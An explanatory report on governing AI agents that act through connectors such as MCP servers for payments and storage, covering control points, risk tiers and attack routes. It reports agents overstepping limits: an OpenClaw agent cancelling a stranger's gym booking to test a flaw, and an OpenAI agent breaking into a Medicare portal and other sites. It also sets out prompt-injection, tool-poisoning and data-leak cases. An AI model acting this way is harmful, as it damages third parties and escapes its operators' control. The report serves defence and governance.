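# Governing AI agents that use connectors to payments, storage and other external systems

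## What connectors are and how an agent acts through them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. A tool is one operation that the agent can invoke, such as "read file" or "issue refund", and a tool call is a request to run a tool with particular inputs. Many of the tools a business cares about belong to systems run by other companies, such as its payment processor, file store and customer database. A connector links an agent to one such service. It gives the agent a set of tools and holds the permission to use them.

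A language model without tools can only advise. Granados (2026) describes how the model suggests steps based on guesses about the state of systems it cannot access, and the user then opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. Connectors spare the user this manual work, but they also remove the point at which the user might have noticed a mistake.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But payment companies already offer connectors that let agents issue refunds and send money.

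Many agents reach connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The best overall measure of its use comes from the project itself, which reported in July that programmers and their build systems were downloading its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One organisation can account for thousands of those downloads, so the figure shows heavy use but not how many organisations run connectors. The same announcement reports that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, a software company.

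Permission to use a connector usually takes the form of an access token, a digital credential that gives its holder set permissions on a service. Each named permission is called a scope. For example, a token for a file store might have the scope "files:read" but not "files:write", so its holder can open documents but not change them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee of an online shop types "refund order 1042" into an assistant that has a connector to Stripe, the payment company. The application the employee types into is the host. For each connector, the host creates a client, a small component that connects to exactly one server, which offers the outside service's tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and security policy.

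To set up the connection, the employee first signs in to Stripe and chooses accounts and permissions on a consent page. The client then receives an access token. The client also requests a list of tools from the server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The host adds this list to the text that the model reads.

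The employee's three-word request then reaches the model along with those descriptions. "Order 1042" is the shop's own number, but Stripe keeps records of charges and refunds, so the model first has to find the matching charge. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* server lists a general reading tool, `stripe_api_read`, which the model can use to fetch recent charges. The model matches the charge by order number if the shop recorded it there, and otherwise infers the match from a name, a date or an amount. It then outputs a call to `stripe_api_write`, with the refund operation, the charge and the sum as inputs. This call is only structured text, so no money has moved yet.

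The host passes that text to the client, which turns it into a tool call and sends it to Stripe's server with the access token. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July revision removed sessions and the opening handshake, so each request is now self-contained and older descriptions of MCP are out of date on this point.

The server next checks the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires it to confirm that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for this server, though these rules are optional for MCP software as a whole. If any of these checks fails, the server returns a 401 error. If the token is good but lacks the necessary scope, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope, and the client can then send the user back to the consent page to ask for it. The server can also check the inputs against the schema,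 which can confirm that the charge identifier has the right form but not that the charge belongs to order 1042.

Stripe marks the refund operation "Human confirmation". In MCP, one way for a server to get this confirmation is to return a request for more input. The host then asks the user, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached. Once the refund goes through, the server returns a result, the host adds it to the model's input, and the model either notifies the employee that the job is done or continues with another step.

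Errors come back along the same path. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients show the model any error from a tool so that it can correct its inputs and try again. A refusal by the service may therefore prompt a second attempt. If the connection breaks while the client is waiting for an answer, the current protocol requires the client to send the request again under a new number. The NSA points out that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated operation has no further effect, so a dropped connection could produce two refunds unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

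### Where a control can act

| Point in the request | Who can act | What a control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The organisation and the host | Leave the connector out, or grant fewer scopes, in which case the server may list fewer tools |
| The model's choice | Whoever writes the model's instructions | Steer the choice, without any guarantee |
| Before the call leaves | The host | Show a person the tool and its inputs, and wait for a yes or no |
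| On the way | A gateway, meaning software between agents and connectors | Block, limit or record the call |
| At the service | The server | Refuse a bad token, a missing scope or invalid inputs; limit the rate of calls; ask for confirmation |
| On the way back | The host | Check the result before the model reads it, and keep a log |

The host is the best placed of these to judge a refund because it holds the whole conversation and can compare the proposed call with what the employee typed. Under MCP's specification, a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, but in a technical standard "should" is a recommendation, and the service receiving the call depends on the host to follow it. Stripe tells its customers to turn on tool approval in their own client, a setting Stripe does not control.

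Since July, the tool's name has appeared in a header, the part of a message that network software can read without opening the rest, so a gateway can filter on it. But Stripe's `stripe_api_write` tool covers both creating a customer and issuing a refund, and the header looks the same for both. An earlier version of Stripe's server listed "create a new refund" as a separate operation, according to a description on the package registry npm. Stripe says its general tools let it offer much of its interface without lengthening the text the model must read. To distinguish a refund from a new customer, a gateway now has to inspect the inputs too, unless the server's developer arranges for the relevant ones to appear in headers, as MCP permits.

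### Read, write and destructive actions

A read action returns data and changes nothing. A write action creates or changes something, and a destructive action is a write that deletes or overwrites existing data. Stripe's connector supports all three: an agent can retrieve a charge, create an invoice or delete a coupon.

MCP lets a server label its tools by whether they can write or destroy data. Many servers don't label their tools, and a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can do both. The labels are only hints, since a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must therefore distrust a server's labels unless they have another reason to trust the server.

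Even an accurate label can mislead someone who is deciding what to allow. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a refund is not destructive, because it adds a record and deletes nothing, even though money leaves the account. Labeling an action as read-only can also mislead, because reading leaves the service's records unchanged but puts outside text in front of the model and gives the agent information that another tool could send elsewhere.

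### Who runs the connector

Stripe runs its own connector, so the same company checks the token and moves the money. Other connectors go through a third party. Composio's *How to integrate Stripe MCP with Grok Build* explains how to link a Stripe account to xAI's coding agent, with Composio holding the Stripe tokens for the user. An organisation that uses this setup relies on Composio's security as well as Stripe's.

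Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server that sits between an agent and other services may not accept a token meant for another service and pass it along. It must obtain its own credential for each service it calls. According to MCP's *Security Best Practices*, one reason is that when a server forwards someone else's token, the receiving service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong source.

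The organisation can also run the server itself. The NSA recommends a local server for private data because it reduces the risk of a leak, and an internal server behind the company's own sign-in deserves more trust than one run by an outsider. But the organisation may still be running code that someone else wrote. A server that an employee downloads to a laptop can have the same privileges as the client, and Model Context Protocol warns that malicious or faulty servers can execute arbitrary commands and permanently destroy data.

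### How an agent differs from an ordinary integration

Companies connected their software to payment services long before agents existed. In an ordinary integration, a programmer decides in advance which request the "refund" button sends, and the charge to refund comes from the order on the screen. A reviewer can read the code and know every request it can send and under what conditions.

MCP's specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and invokes them based on its reading of the context and the user's words. A reviewer can list what an agent is able to do, because its tools and scopes set that limit, but its actions within the limit depend on the text in its context. The NSA's guidance gives an example in which two travel assistants receive the same request, and one connects it to an earlier email about holiday plans while the other treats it as new.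 The context also includes tool descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, regardless of the tools' merits.

This dependence on text makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. It works because language models follow instructions they find in content and, as Model Context Protocol acknowledges, cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. In the refund case, a customer's complaint might include an instruction to refund every order from the past year.

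An agent that obeys that line becomes a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone induces to use its own permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. The customer has no access to the shop's Stripe account; the agent does. (MCP's security documentation mostly uses the term for a narrower flaw, in which an attacker exploits a consent that the user gave earlier to obtain a token.)

### Why a valid token settles so little

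Stripe could receive the same refund request, made through the same tool with the same inputs and token, whether the employee asked for it, the agent matched the order to the wrong charge, the agent followed a planted instruction, or an intruder copied the token. A token of this kind works for whoever presents it, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers can take tokens from a client's storage or a server's logs.

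The information that would distinguish these cases is mostly in the conversation, which the service does not receive. This is deliberate, because MCP's designers wanted servers to get only the information they need, so that a payment company cannot read everything an employee discusses with an assistant. This privacy protection also prevents the service from comparing the request with the instruction behind it.

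A user's consent to a connector does not show that they would approve of every action the agent takes through it. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) points out that the user consents once, when the token is granted, but the agent may use that token hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Dissanayaka adds that the token check confirms the grant is valid but not that the agent should have made the call.

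Services can learn a little more than they can from the token alone. MCP clients are supposed to identify themselves with each request, and from December 2026 Stripe's server will stop accepting its older general keys and require either an agent-specific key or a user's sign-in. These measures help Stripe recognise which program is calling, but they don't show who chose the refund.

The same problem affects the records that investigators consult afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. Every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

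## How agents with connectors cause harm

An agent with connectors can cause harm in three ways. An outsider can manipulate it through text it reads. It can misread or exceed its task without an attacker. An intruder can also take over a tool or credential it depends on. The outside service often cannot distinguish these cases, but an organisation should identify which ones it is exposed to, because a fix for one may not prevent another. For example, clearer instructions from employees reduce misreadings, but they do not stop an agent from following an instruction that a customer planted in an email.

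### Manipulation through text the agent reads

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, while in an indirect one, the attacker hides them in something the model will read later. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs and code comments among the hiding places. Connectors mostly add indirect risk, because each one gives the model new material to read, some of it written by outsiders.

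The person supplying the text can also be a colleague. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider is not in the IT group that holds such privileges.

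Theft of data needs more than a planted instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes it possible:

- **Private data:** the agent can read something the attacker wants.
- **Untrusted content:** the agent reads text that an outsider can write, which gives the attacker a way to instruct it.
- **An outward channel:** the agent can do something that an outsider can observe, such as sending a message.

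An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to data worth stealing, the attacker can reach the agent, and there is a way to get the data out.

The three often come from different connectors. The example in PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* combines Confluence, which many companies use as an internal wiki, with Zendesk, a system for customer support tickets. The agent can read the wiki, and it can read and reply to tickets. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products and so has an interest in the risk, but the example is easy to check by following the requests:

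1. A customer files a ticket that includes an instruction to the agent: find a certain internal article and post it as a reply.
2. An employee asks the agent to work through the open tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket, and the customer's instruction enters the model's context beside the employee's.
4. The model follows the customer's instruction and calls the tool that reads the wiki. The wiki's server finds a valid token with permission to read, and returns the article.
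5. The model calls the tool that replies to tickets, with the article's text as the input. The ticket system also finds a valid token, and the customer receives the article.

Both services acted within their permissions. The employee asked for something ordinary, and an administrator could have had a good reason to approve each connector separately, but combining them made the leak possible. The ticket connector would still carry some risk by itself, because an agent that can read every customer's tickets could copy one customer's details into a reply to another.

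Some connectors complete the trifecta on their own. PromptArmor lists what common business connectors bring in and what each can do. A few of them compare as follows.

| Connector | Private data | Text an outsider can write | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Contracts, credentials, legal letters | Any incoming message or attachment | Send or forward a message |
| Shared file library | Internal documents | Files from external guests | Create a sharing link or invite a recipient |
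| Code repository | Private code, security advisories | Issues and comments from outside contributors | Post an issue or comment, if outsiders can see it |
| Customer database | Contact details, contract terms | Web forms and incoming email | Usually needs a second connector |

Email is the hardest case because a company cannot stop strangers from writing to it, and an assistant that cannot read the inbox is of little use for email. Removing the agent's ability to send email removes one part of the combination, provided the agent has no other way to send data out.

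The trifecta describes only leaks, so an organisation that relies on it alone will miss other damage. For example, an attacker who plants an instruction to refund every order needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and can issue refunds, whether or not it can see anything secret. PromptArmor therefore widens the third condition to cover any lasting effect on a connected system, which makes its version better for judging a payment connector.

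### How often prompt injection succeeds

The software security group OWASP puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models. Huang and colleagues report that Microsoft's security response team counts indirect prompt injection among the most common techniques in real incidents. Attackers clearly use it, but how often it works against a particular agent is harder to determine.

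Huang and colleagues compared the risk of tool poisoning in seven widely used MCP clients, most of them tools for programmers. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or settings, and the model reads them when it decides which tool to use. The researchers first graded each client's risk from published reports of its flaws and defences, then ran controlled attacks and intercepted the resulting tool calls. They graded Claude Desktop and Claude Code low to medium, Gemini CLI medium, Cursor and Continue medium to high, and Cline high. Langflow, in which users assemble their own workflows, ranged from low to high. In the tests, Claude Desktop showed strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several attacks, including ones that led it to invoke tools without authorisation.

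These grades are judgements, and nobody can convert them into a probability. They also partly assume their own conclusion. A client counts as low risk if it keeps the user's instructions separate from tool output, requires a person to approve execution and limits how far the agent can chain calls together. These criteria are sensible, but a client meets them by having the features, even if users pay no attention to what they approve. The comparison does support assessing the client along with the model, because the client determines how much a manipulated model can do.

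Huang and colleagues review earlier research in which attacks often succeeded. In one experiment, attackers who slipped a handful of malicious documents into a large knowledge base got the answer they wanted in nearly 90% of cases. In tests of agents with tools on the InjecAgent benchmark, including one built on GPT-4, more forceful wording could nearly double the attacker's success. Neither figure is a fair estimate for a model released in 2026, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the knowledge-base experiment measured false answers, which do less damage than unauthorised tool calls.

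An organisation therefore needs an attack success rate for the model and client it plans to use, and it needs to know how the tester measured it. A rate per attempt is very different from a rate per attacker, because an attacker may try many times. A fixed set of attacks makes a model look safer than it is if the developer has already seen that set. Testing with an attacker who adjusts the wording after each failure is more realistic. Some testers count an attack as successful when the model begins to comply, while others require the harmful tool call to go through.

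The number of attempts matters because an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rates in this table are illustrative and do not come from any test.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
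| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In the wiki-and-ticket example, each ticket gives an attacker another attempt. A customer can file dozens under different names, and an attacker can send the same text to hundreds of companies that use similar agents. Even if a model resists 999 in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once.

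Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is a rough guide. If a model reliably ignores a certain text, sending it again gains the attacker very little. Failed attempts may also alert the company, which can then block the sender. But attackers learn from failure too, and one study reviewed by Huang and colleagues found that attacks combining several techniques succeeded more often. Still, a low success rate per attempt is acceptable when a success would do minor, reversible harm, and much less acceptable when one success could send out a confidential file. Approval steps and other defences can lower the odds further, some more than others.

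### Overreach with no attacker

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported on a man named Andrew, who had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to book his gym classes. Nobody had planted an instruction or stolen a password. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case the day after the report.

According to the report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent told Andrew within minutes that it had found a way to book classes several weeks in advance, well beyond what the gym's system was supposed to permit. Accounts differ on what came next. The directorate and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) report that the agent made such bookings, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it offered Andrew the option.

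Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by trying to cancel the first person's place, and the cancellation went through. Andrew moved up to third. When he asked the agent to put the other person back, it replied, "I have no way to restore them."

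Andrew had asked a question, and the agent answered it by trying a cancellation. Because the system was live, the cancellation took effect. An employee with the same idea would probably have hesitated, knowing that a stranger had been waiting for that place. The agent's instructions did not mention other customers, because most people would not think to include them.

The booking system was also at fault, because a server that checked whether the reservation belonged to Andrew would have refused the request. The directorate therefore advises users to keep a person in the loop, particularly where an agent deals with third-party services or other people, and advises companies that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. An organisation choosing connectors controls only its own side of the connection and cannot inspect the permission checks of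 every service its agents use. Agents will sometimes be the first to find that a check is missing.

The Australian Signals Directorate classes the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that defeats the intention behind it. Its joint guidance with its partners gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. More capable agents may do this more often. In Andrew's case, a weaker agent would probably have told him that the class was full.

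Overreach can also result from ordinary errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents make things up, lose track of a task as the context grows, misstate how confident they are, and respond differently to small changes in wording. They distinguish capability (whether an agent can do a task) from reliability (whether it does the task every time). A demonstration shows only capability. The shop's refund agent might match the order to the right charge in every trial the manager watches, then a month later pick a different customer with the same surname. At an error rate of 1%, 2,000 refunds would include about 20 mistakes.

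Reid and colleagues also explain why success in programming is a poor guide to other work. Programs can check much of an agent's code automatically, so errors surface quickly, but in law a qualified person has to judge the result. Many connector tasks are more like law than programming. No automatic test can confirm that the shop refunded a customer who deserved it. In long tasks, an early error also carries over into every later step. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record may then email that customer, change the address and close the case, with each step consistent with the last.

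### A compromised tool or credential

Here the attacker goes after the machinery around the model. In the agencies' hypothetical case of the procurement agent, described earlier, an attacker altered contracts and approved payments. The steps that led there show how several reasonable decisions can add up to a serious loss:

1. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access.
2. It reviews those permissions once, at the start, and never again.
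3. Other agents come to depend on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it.
4. An attacker compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that everyone had considered low-risk.
5. Through that tool the attacker gains the use of the agent's permissions, without setting off an alert.

The attacker gained the permissions of the most powerful part of the system by targeting the weakest. An organisation that rates each tool by what the tool itself does would have rated this one as low risk. It is better to rate a tool by what the agent using it can do, since whoever controls the tool's output may be able to steer the agent.

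The agencies describe a related hypothetical failure in an agent that sorts support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges. The system sets the agent's permissions at start-up and reuses them for every later request, so when an attacker takes over the component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the organisation has not separated its agents, the attacker then reaches neighbouring ones that handle billing and refunds, and can cause financial loss even if the ticket agent has no payment connector.

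A compromised component can put malicious instructions in its tool descriptions and results, which the model reads. The attack works as a prompt injection, but it comes from a source the organisation chose to install, so a filter that examines only customer messages will miss it. Some tools behave well until an organisation approves them and then turn malicious, so a single review offers limited protection.

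Stealing an agent's credentials is simpler than manipulating its model. The intruder copies a token or key and sends requests directly to the service, without involving the language model, so the developer's efforts to make the model resist manipulation do not prevent this attack. The agencies warn that theft becomes easier when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. If a shared key is stolen, the company cannot cancel it without stopping every agent that uses it.

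OpenClaw, for example, stored credentials without encryption, so any other program on the same computer could read them, according to Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*. An attacker could also steal them through prompt injection, by placing text on a web page that causes the agent to reveal a key. The attacker could then use the key without the agent. The university identifies "skills", programs that OpenClaw users write and share to help the agent with specific tasks, as another possible route for attackers.

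There is less evidence for this route than for the others. The procurement and ticket cases are scenarios that security agencies wrote to illustrate a risk, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. But stolen credentials and compromised suppliers are old problems in computer security, and agents are exposed to them too.

### Internet access and code can bypass the connector list

An organisation that has reviewed every connector knows what its agent can reach only if the agent has no other way to act. Most AI applications have built-in abilities, and PromptArmor points out that these may supply one or two parts of the lethal trifecta before anyone adds a connector. Web browsing exposes the agent to untrusted content, because anyone can publish a page. It can also send data out, because the server that receives a request can record what was in it. In the wiki-and-ticket example,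 if the company removed the agent's ability to reply to tickets but left web search on, the agent could still send data out through its web requests.

Tools labelled "read-only" can also leak data. A search tool changes nothing in the service it searches, but it sends the query to someone else's computer, and a manipulated agent can put private data in that query. Uploaded files and memories that the application keeps from earlier conversations can also bring sensitive material into a session, even if the employee has not used a connector to fetch it.

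An agent that can write and run a program can contact any service its network connection allows, using whatever credentials it can find, even if the organisation has provided no tool for that service. A gateway that checks tool calls may record only that the agent ran some code. It can inspect the requests that the code sends only if the organisation routes that traffic through it too.

An agent can stray far from its assigned task, as an OpenAI agent researching medical spending did in June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare early on 19 June, Australian time. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved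 both public and non-public material.

OpenAI told the Australian government that its agent had read parts of internal program files and settings. It said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

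The agent could reach the Medicare portal over the public internet, and its task gave it a reason to look there. No reported part of the incident depended on a Medicare connector. A list of approved connectors would not have mentioned Medicare, so someone reading it would have had no warning.

The case is weaker evidence about the agents that companies buy, because it involved an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. A commercial product might have stopped at the first refusal. But the case does not seem to have been a single lapse. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers identified at least 12 more websites where agents had acted without authorisation. Some of these agents posted messages and shared data to communicate with one another. The researchers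 attributed the agents to OpenAI only tentatively.

OpenAI ran the agent and had the records that revealed the breach, but it still took almost eight weeks to document it. Its security team had done so by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it the next day, and they confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

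Beyond the portal, the government set up a taskforce and, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), now plans to create an AI safety regulator.

Before an organisation decides which connectors to allow, it should find out whether the agent can browse the open web or run code, and which addresses it can reach when it does. If the agent can reach any address on the internet, refusing a connector removes a convenient route to a service, and perhaps the credential for it, but the agent may still be able to reach the service another way.

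## Sorting connectors by sensitivity

An organisation with dozens of connectors can sort them into sensitivity tiers and set controls for each tier, since it cannot examine every connector equally closely. A weather lookup might need only a log, while a refund connector might need a spending limit and a person to approve each payment.

Published schemes variously classify the data a tool can reach, what the tool does, the whole AI system around it, or where the connector came from. The choice matters because the same connector can rank low on one scheme and high on another. The shop's refund tool handles little more than a name and an order number, so it ranks low by data, but it can pay out money that the shop may never get back.

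### Sorting by data

The NSA advises organisations to align tools and models with data classification zones. One zone might hold tools for public data, such as weather reports. Tools that handle health records, financial information or other regulated data belong in a separate zone with explicit access controls.

This suits organisations that already classify their data. If a company has marked its payroll folder confidential, any connector that can open the folder starts out as confidential too. But a zone doesn't account for what a tool can do, which is why the refund tool ranks so low. It also reflects only current use, and someone may later connect a harmless weather tool to sensitive data.

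Some connectors span two zones. The NSA describes a GitHub connector that could read and write across all of a user's code repositories, private and public. A compromised tool could copy private code into a public repository. Moving the connector to the confidential zone would not prevent this, because the connector would still have access to the public repositories. The organisation would have to cut off its access to either the private or the public repositories.

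### Sorting by action

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway specification with three risk levels for tools. Low-risk tools typically read data or make changes that are trivial to undo. Medium-risk tools write data, but their changes can probably be reversed or are limited in size. High-risk tools make destructive writes, export data in bulk or could otherwise do widespread damage.

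Bulk exports are an unusual entry because they only read data. A scheme that separated only reading from writing would put a tool that downloads the whole customer database in the safest class. Refunds are harder to classify. A refund cannot exceed the order's value, which suggests medium sensitivity, but the shop cannot easily get the money back, which suggests high.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sorts tools into "observe", "propose" and "act". An observe tool reads, a propose tool prepares a change for a person to review, and an act tool makes the change directly. He writes about agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs a company's applications across many computers. He treats deletion separately and forbids it on live systems. He is a single independent researcher and reports no measurements, so the scheme rests on his reasoning alone. The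 propose tier is its most useful idea, because an organisation can build propose versions of many tools that it would not trust an agent to use directly. The shop could offer "draft refund" instead of "issue refund".

Podala Narasimha also points out that harm can depend on a tool's inputs. For example, setting the number of running copies of an application to five may be routine, but using the same tool to set it to zero shuts the application down. Stripe's general writing tool has the same problem, since it can create a customer record or issue a refund. An organisation that labels whole tools has to label such a tool according to its most dangerous use.

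MCP has no tiers. Its developers can attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool, and Model Context Protocol sets cautious defaults for the ones they leave out:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
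| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or outside content | True |

Clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed the annotations when asking for approval. The closest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's connector, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI requires developers to apply three of the same labels, which mark whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems or publishes anything. Administrators have a simpler choice. They can enable an app's read actions, its write actions or both, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Some apps offer no such control, so the administrator must accept or refuse the whole app. ChatGPT also has a permission setting that lets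 it carry out "low-risk" actions without asking. A company that chooses this setting relies on OpenAI's judgment of what is low-risk, which may differ from its own.

### Sorting whole systems

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* divides the university's AI systems into three risk levels, and staff must classify a system before they deploy it. A low-risk system handles low-risk data, has read-only access, serves internal purposes and does nothing that is hard to undo. A moderate-risk system may analyse internal business data, inform internal decisions or use tools within a fixed workflow. A system is high risk if its tool calls affect administrative, high-risk or health data, if it works across the university's main record systems without human oversight, or if its actions are hard to undo.

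Stanford's scheme places a system at a risk level if it meets "any of" that level's conditions. This works for the high level, where one serious property should be enough, but not for the low level. A chatbot that summarises medical records meets one of the low-risk conditions because it only reads data, even though that data belongs at a much higher level. An organisation that copies the scheme should require a low-risk system to meet all the low-risk conditions.

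Stanford also puts each system in one of three deployment categories. An individual agent works for one person under that person's credentials, and its main danger is that data leaks through prompts and attachments. An internal workflow agent often has elevated privileges, so a single error can repeat across many records. An external-facing agent serves applicants, patients or the public, who may receive false or biased answers. The same email connector might need modest controls in a personal assistant and much stricter ones in an admissions chatbot.

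*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a more elaborate method. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the routes by which data can leave. Any score of 3 makes the agent high risk, as does full autonomy. If the highest score is 2, the agent is medium risk.

The framework also averages the twelve scores, but under the published rules the average never changes the tier. An agent that scores 1 on everything is low risk. One score of 2 makes it at least medium risk, and one score of 3 makes it high risk, regardless of the other eleven.

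The scheme is of limited use for sorting connectors, because access to third-party systems scores a 3 by itself. An agent that only looked up the weather from an outside company would be in the top tier, but Liu and colleagues rate a typical payment and purchasing agent as medium risk. They give it 1 for reversibility and 1 for authority to act, although their scale reserves 3 for full authority to execute transactions. They call the scores illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the scale differently. An organisation can easily test for this by having two people score the same connector separately and comparing the results.

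Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has a framework that is also abbreviated ARC but has no connection to TrustX. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, classify an agent by its capabilities, such as making business transactions, managing files or searching the internet. They argue that sorting individual tools is too granular, because many products do the same job and one connector can do many jobs. (Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has a separate framework for agentic AI.)

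Each capability has a list of possible risks, which the organisation rates from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. It sets a threshold for each rating and deals with the risks that reach both. In a worked example, a web research agent has 38 applicable risks. Thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leave the company with 10 risks and 17 associated controls.

The two thresholds make the list manageable, but they can remove rare disasters from it. In that example, a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no further treatment. An organisation using this method for payments or deletion should add a rule that keeps every catastrophic risk on the list, however unlikely it seems.

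### Sorting by source or permitted use

A connector's source gives some indication of whether its description and labels can be trusted. OpenAI does not verify the custom apps that customers add to ChatGPT, and it advises them to add only applications they know and trust. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes some protection even for custom apps, including a block on domains known to be malicious. But source is a poor guide to how much damage a connector can do, since an agent using Stripe's official connector can still refund the wrong customer.

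Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps and automated workflows, lets administrators sort connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups. A workflow cannot combine a business connector with a non-business one. For many connectors, administrators can also allow or block individual actions.

The grouping is valuable because, unlike a label on a single connector, it restricts which connectors an agent can use together. A company could use it to keep its internal files away from employees' personal accounts. But it probably would not have stopped the leak from the wiki to the support ticket, because an administrator would have good reason to classify both as business connectors, and the policy would then let the agent use them together.

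### Who assigns the label and who checks it

| Scheme | What gets the label | Who assigns it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's data zones | Tools and models | The organisation | The organisation |
| OpenPort | Each tool | The operator of the application | The operator |
| Observe, propose, act | Each tool | The team that runs the gateway | The same team |
| MCP annotations | Each tool | The server's developer | Nobody, unless the client or organisation does |
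| ChatGPT labels | Each tool | The plugin's developer | OpenAI, when it reviews a plugin; the customer, for custom apps |
| Stanford | The whole system | The system's owner | University reviewers, for high-risk and third-party systems |
| TrustX ARC | The whole agent | Whoever fills in the questionnaire | Possibly an outside party, for high-risk agents |
| GovTech's framework | The agent's capabilities | The developers | A central governance team |
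| Power Platform groups | Each connector | An administrator | The organisation |

Software can enforce a label even if nobody has checked that it is correct. Power Platform can stop a workflow from mixing connectors from two groups, but it cannot check whether the administrator put each connector in the right group. Likewise, OpenPort's gateway can hold back every call marked high-risk, but it will let through calls to a tool that the operator has wrongly marked as low risk.

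MCP's designers argued about this when they introduced the annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust, and Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project let each client decide how much weight to give the annotations. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely on their labels. According to Model Context Protocol, though, most clients don't distinguish between trusted and untrusted servers and treat installation as a sign of trust.

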